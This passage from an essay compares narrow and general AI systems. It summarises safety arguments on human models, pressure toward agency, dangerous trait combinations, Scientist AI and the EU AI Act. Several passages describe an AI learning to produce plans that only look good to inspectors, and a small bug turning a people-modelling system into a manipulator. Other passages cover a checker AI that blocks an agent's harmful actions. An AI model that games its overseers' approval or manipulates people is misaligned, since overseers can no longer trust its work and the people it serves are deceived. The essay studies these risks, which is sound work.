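Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue the opposite in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They were writing about AGI, not narrow systems such as automated taxis or shop assistants. They wanted researchers to put more effort into designs that avoid human models, which are parts of a system that represent how people think, choose or approve.

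Kumar and Garrabrant worry, among other things, that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI models people. Suppose an AI designs a city's public transport and engineers check the plans. A plan that looks good to them probably is good if the AI has no information about what they approve of. But if the AI has a model of their approval, it may have found a plan that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

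For example, suppose that half of the plans are good, and that inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved plans are good. If the AI learns to make bad plans look better, so that inspectors approve 60% of the bad ones, only 60% of the approved plans are good.

How much this matters for a working system depends on what its inspectors measure. A robotaxi can't improve its crash record by impressing people, but staff who read a service agent's chats may prefer a friendly, confident answer to a correct one. T-Tech checked each claim against documents and customer records, a method that depends less on the reader's impression.

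Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a small change, such as a bug, could make a system with an accurate model of people manipulate them. An error that reversed the goal of a puzzle-solving program would give it an odd goal that had little to do with people, but the same error in a system built to satisfy people's preferences could make it work against them.

By 2021, Garrabrant was emphasizing more how hard it is for an overseer to distinguish between an AI modelling people and an AI manipulating them. If an AI's job involves only physics, any sign that it is modelling people is a warning. The same sign would be useless as a warning for a service agent, because working out what will calm a customer is part of its job, so the overseer would have to distinguish reassurance from manipulation.

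Kumar and Garrabrant concede that human models are hard to avoid:

- It is unclear how to get enough benefit from a system without one, even if it is brilliant at proving theorems.
- Most tasks reveal something about people. A transport plan has to suit passengers, and even a puzzle carries information about whoever designed it.
- Explicit instructions usually leave out something people care about, and a system may need a model of people to fill the gap.
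- Modelling people may simply be the best way to do many jobs well.

The last point applies to any negotiation in which people can bring up whatever they like. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is therefore more useful as a reason not to build a negotiator than as a guide to building a safe one.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that avoiding human models would also mean giving up much human oversight. When people judge how an AI reached a result, and not just the result, their feedback teaches it about people. Using made-up numbers, Shah guessed that such feedback might increase the information about humans in a physics system tenfold, but in a sales or marketing system by only about 1%. The comparison is plausible, and it suggests that developers should supervise service agents and negotiators closely, because these systems need to model people anyway and supervision would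 teach them little more about people. Shah agreed that it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

### Pressure to merge and to act

Drexler's wider proposal was to use many bounded AI services instead of one general agent. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that the services would stay separate. People use mostly the same mental abilities for different jobs, and if AI services do too, merging them may be more efficient. Combining services to do new tasks would also require a broad understanding of the world, so a system that managed them could be dangerous even if the individual services were not.

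Ngo also expected companies to remove people from decisions. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep one, and it might give the AI an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

Customer service supports part of Ngo's argument, since Intercom and T-Tech both built on general models. But like Waymo, they then trained specialised versions. The systems at these companies share abilities learned in training, but no single deployed agent does every job.

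The writer Gwern Branwen is more concerned with the pressure to let systems act. Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* contrasts agents with tools such as Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves you to drive. Branwen argues that people would rather reach their destination without having to drive than get directions.

Human approval also limits speed. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, faster software can at most double the overall speed. If staff approval takes up nine tenths of the time needed for a refund, even an instant reply from the AI would speed up refunds by only about 11%. The faster the AI gets, the more a company can gain by removing the person.

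Branwen also argues that agents learn and reason better than tools because they can choose what information to gather. For example, a service agent that can ask a question or look up a record will understand more requests than one that has to answer from the customer's first message. An agent can also choose not to act, so Branwen reasons that with enough data it should perform at least as well as a tool.

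However, an agent that can issue refunds can issue wrong ones while it learns, and a company that has to pay for them may prefer a tool, or close supervision like Alibaba's. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise argues that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

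Breadth makes it easier for a company to give in to this pressure. T-Tech could probably let its model pay bonuses by adding one tool, because the model can already read a request and apply the rules. No extra tool would turn Cornelisse and colleagues' small driving network into a refund agent. A broad system can still be safe, but its safety depends more on the company keeping limits that are easy and often profitable to loosen.

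### Dangerous combinations

This fits Aguirre's view that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre adds that pushing one of the three very far tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Aguirre gives an auction-bidding bot as an example of a relatively harmless system, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. If its makers built the bot on a general language model so that it could haggle in words, it would gain much of the generality it lacks.

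Aguirre wants liability law to reflect this. Companies that built or ran systems high in all three traits would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless, and any one of them might have to pay for all the harm. A company that could show its system was weak, narrow or passive would face ordinary liability. Aguirre would exempt self-driving cars from the stricter rule because they are narrow, but notes that they need extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough.

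Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also think dangerous agency requires three traits, but theirs are intelligence, the ability to act in the world and the pursuit of goals. They suggest several ways to make an agent safer: narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions, limiting how far ahead it can plan, and having another AI check its proposed actions. Only narrowing its knowledge conflicts directly with the needs of a system that deals with people in an open setting, so a service agent could still have the other three.

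Their main proposal, Scientist AI, is a system with broad knowledge and no goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. They argue that a system can model people, including dishonest people, without being an agent itself.

Ordinary language models learn to continue what people write, so they may also imitate people's lies and self-interest. Scientist AI would treat a statement only as evidence that somebody made it. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company says its product is safe, and the system would record that the company said so and estimate separately whether the product is safe. A buyer's AI would need to do the same when a seller claims to have a better offer.

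Even a system that only makes predictions can influence people. An election forecast, for example, may change how they vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict what would happen if its forecast had no effect. They also want a training method under which each question has exactly one correct probability, so that the system cannot choose an answer for its consequences. They acknowledge that real training would only approximate this.

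Scientist AI is meant to have no reason of its own to manipulate anyone, but its users might. Someone could ask it which message would most likely make a seller accept £61, then send that message. Bengio and colleagues warn that people could use the system to write tailored propaganda or turn it into an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later formal argument from Bengio's group, also accepts that a safe predictor could become part of an agentic system.

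The same predictor could check an agent's actions and block any that seem too likely to cause harm. Suppose a service agent drafts a message to a customer who wants to cancel a contract. The predictor could estimate how likely the message is to leave the customer with a false belief about the contract. This estimate requires a good model of people, so a checker with broader capabilities could make the whole system safer. Waymo's checking layer does a similar job for a car's proposed path, but physical limits and traffic laws are much easier to write down than a definition of what misleads a customer.

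### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, distinguishes general-purpose models from general-purpose systems. A general-purpose model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. A general-purpose system uses such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes.

A service agent built on Qwen therefore contains a general-purpose model, but whether it is a general-purpose system depends on how well the company has narrowed it. The car dealer's assistant could clearly serve more than one purpose. An agent that reliably refused requests outside its role would more plausibly count as narrow. A small network that could only predict traffic would probably meet neither definition.

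The duties for a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it works, fall mainly on its original developer. A company that trains the model further takes on some of them only if it changes the model substantially. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used for the original training. Further training on a few thousand conversations, as at T-Tech, would use far less than that.

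Other parts of the Act depend on what a system is for or how it treats people. AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness generally counts as high-risk, even if the model behind it is narrow. The Act also prohibits deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. This ban applies to narrow systems too, including those that only negotiate.

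The definition of a general-purpose system does not depend on how much it may do on its own. A bank's agent that could close accounts would be no more "general-purpose" than one that could only read them, although its mistakes could do far more harm. Aguirre's liability rule could treat the two agents differently, because it takes autonomy into account.
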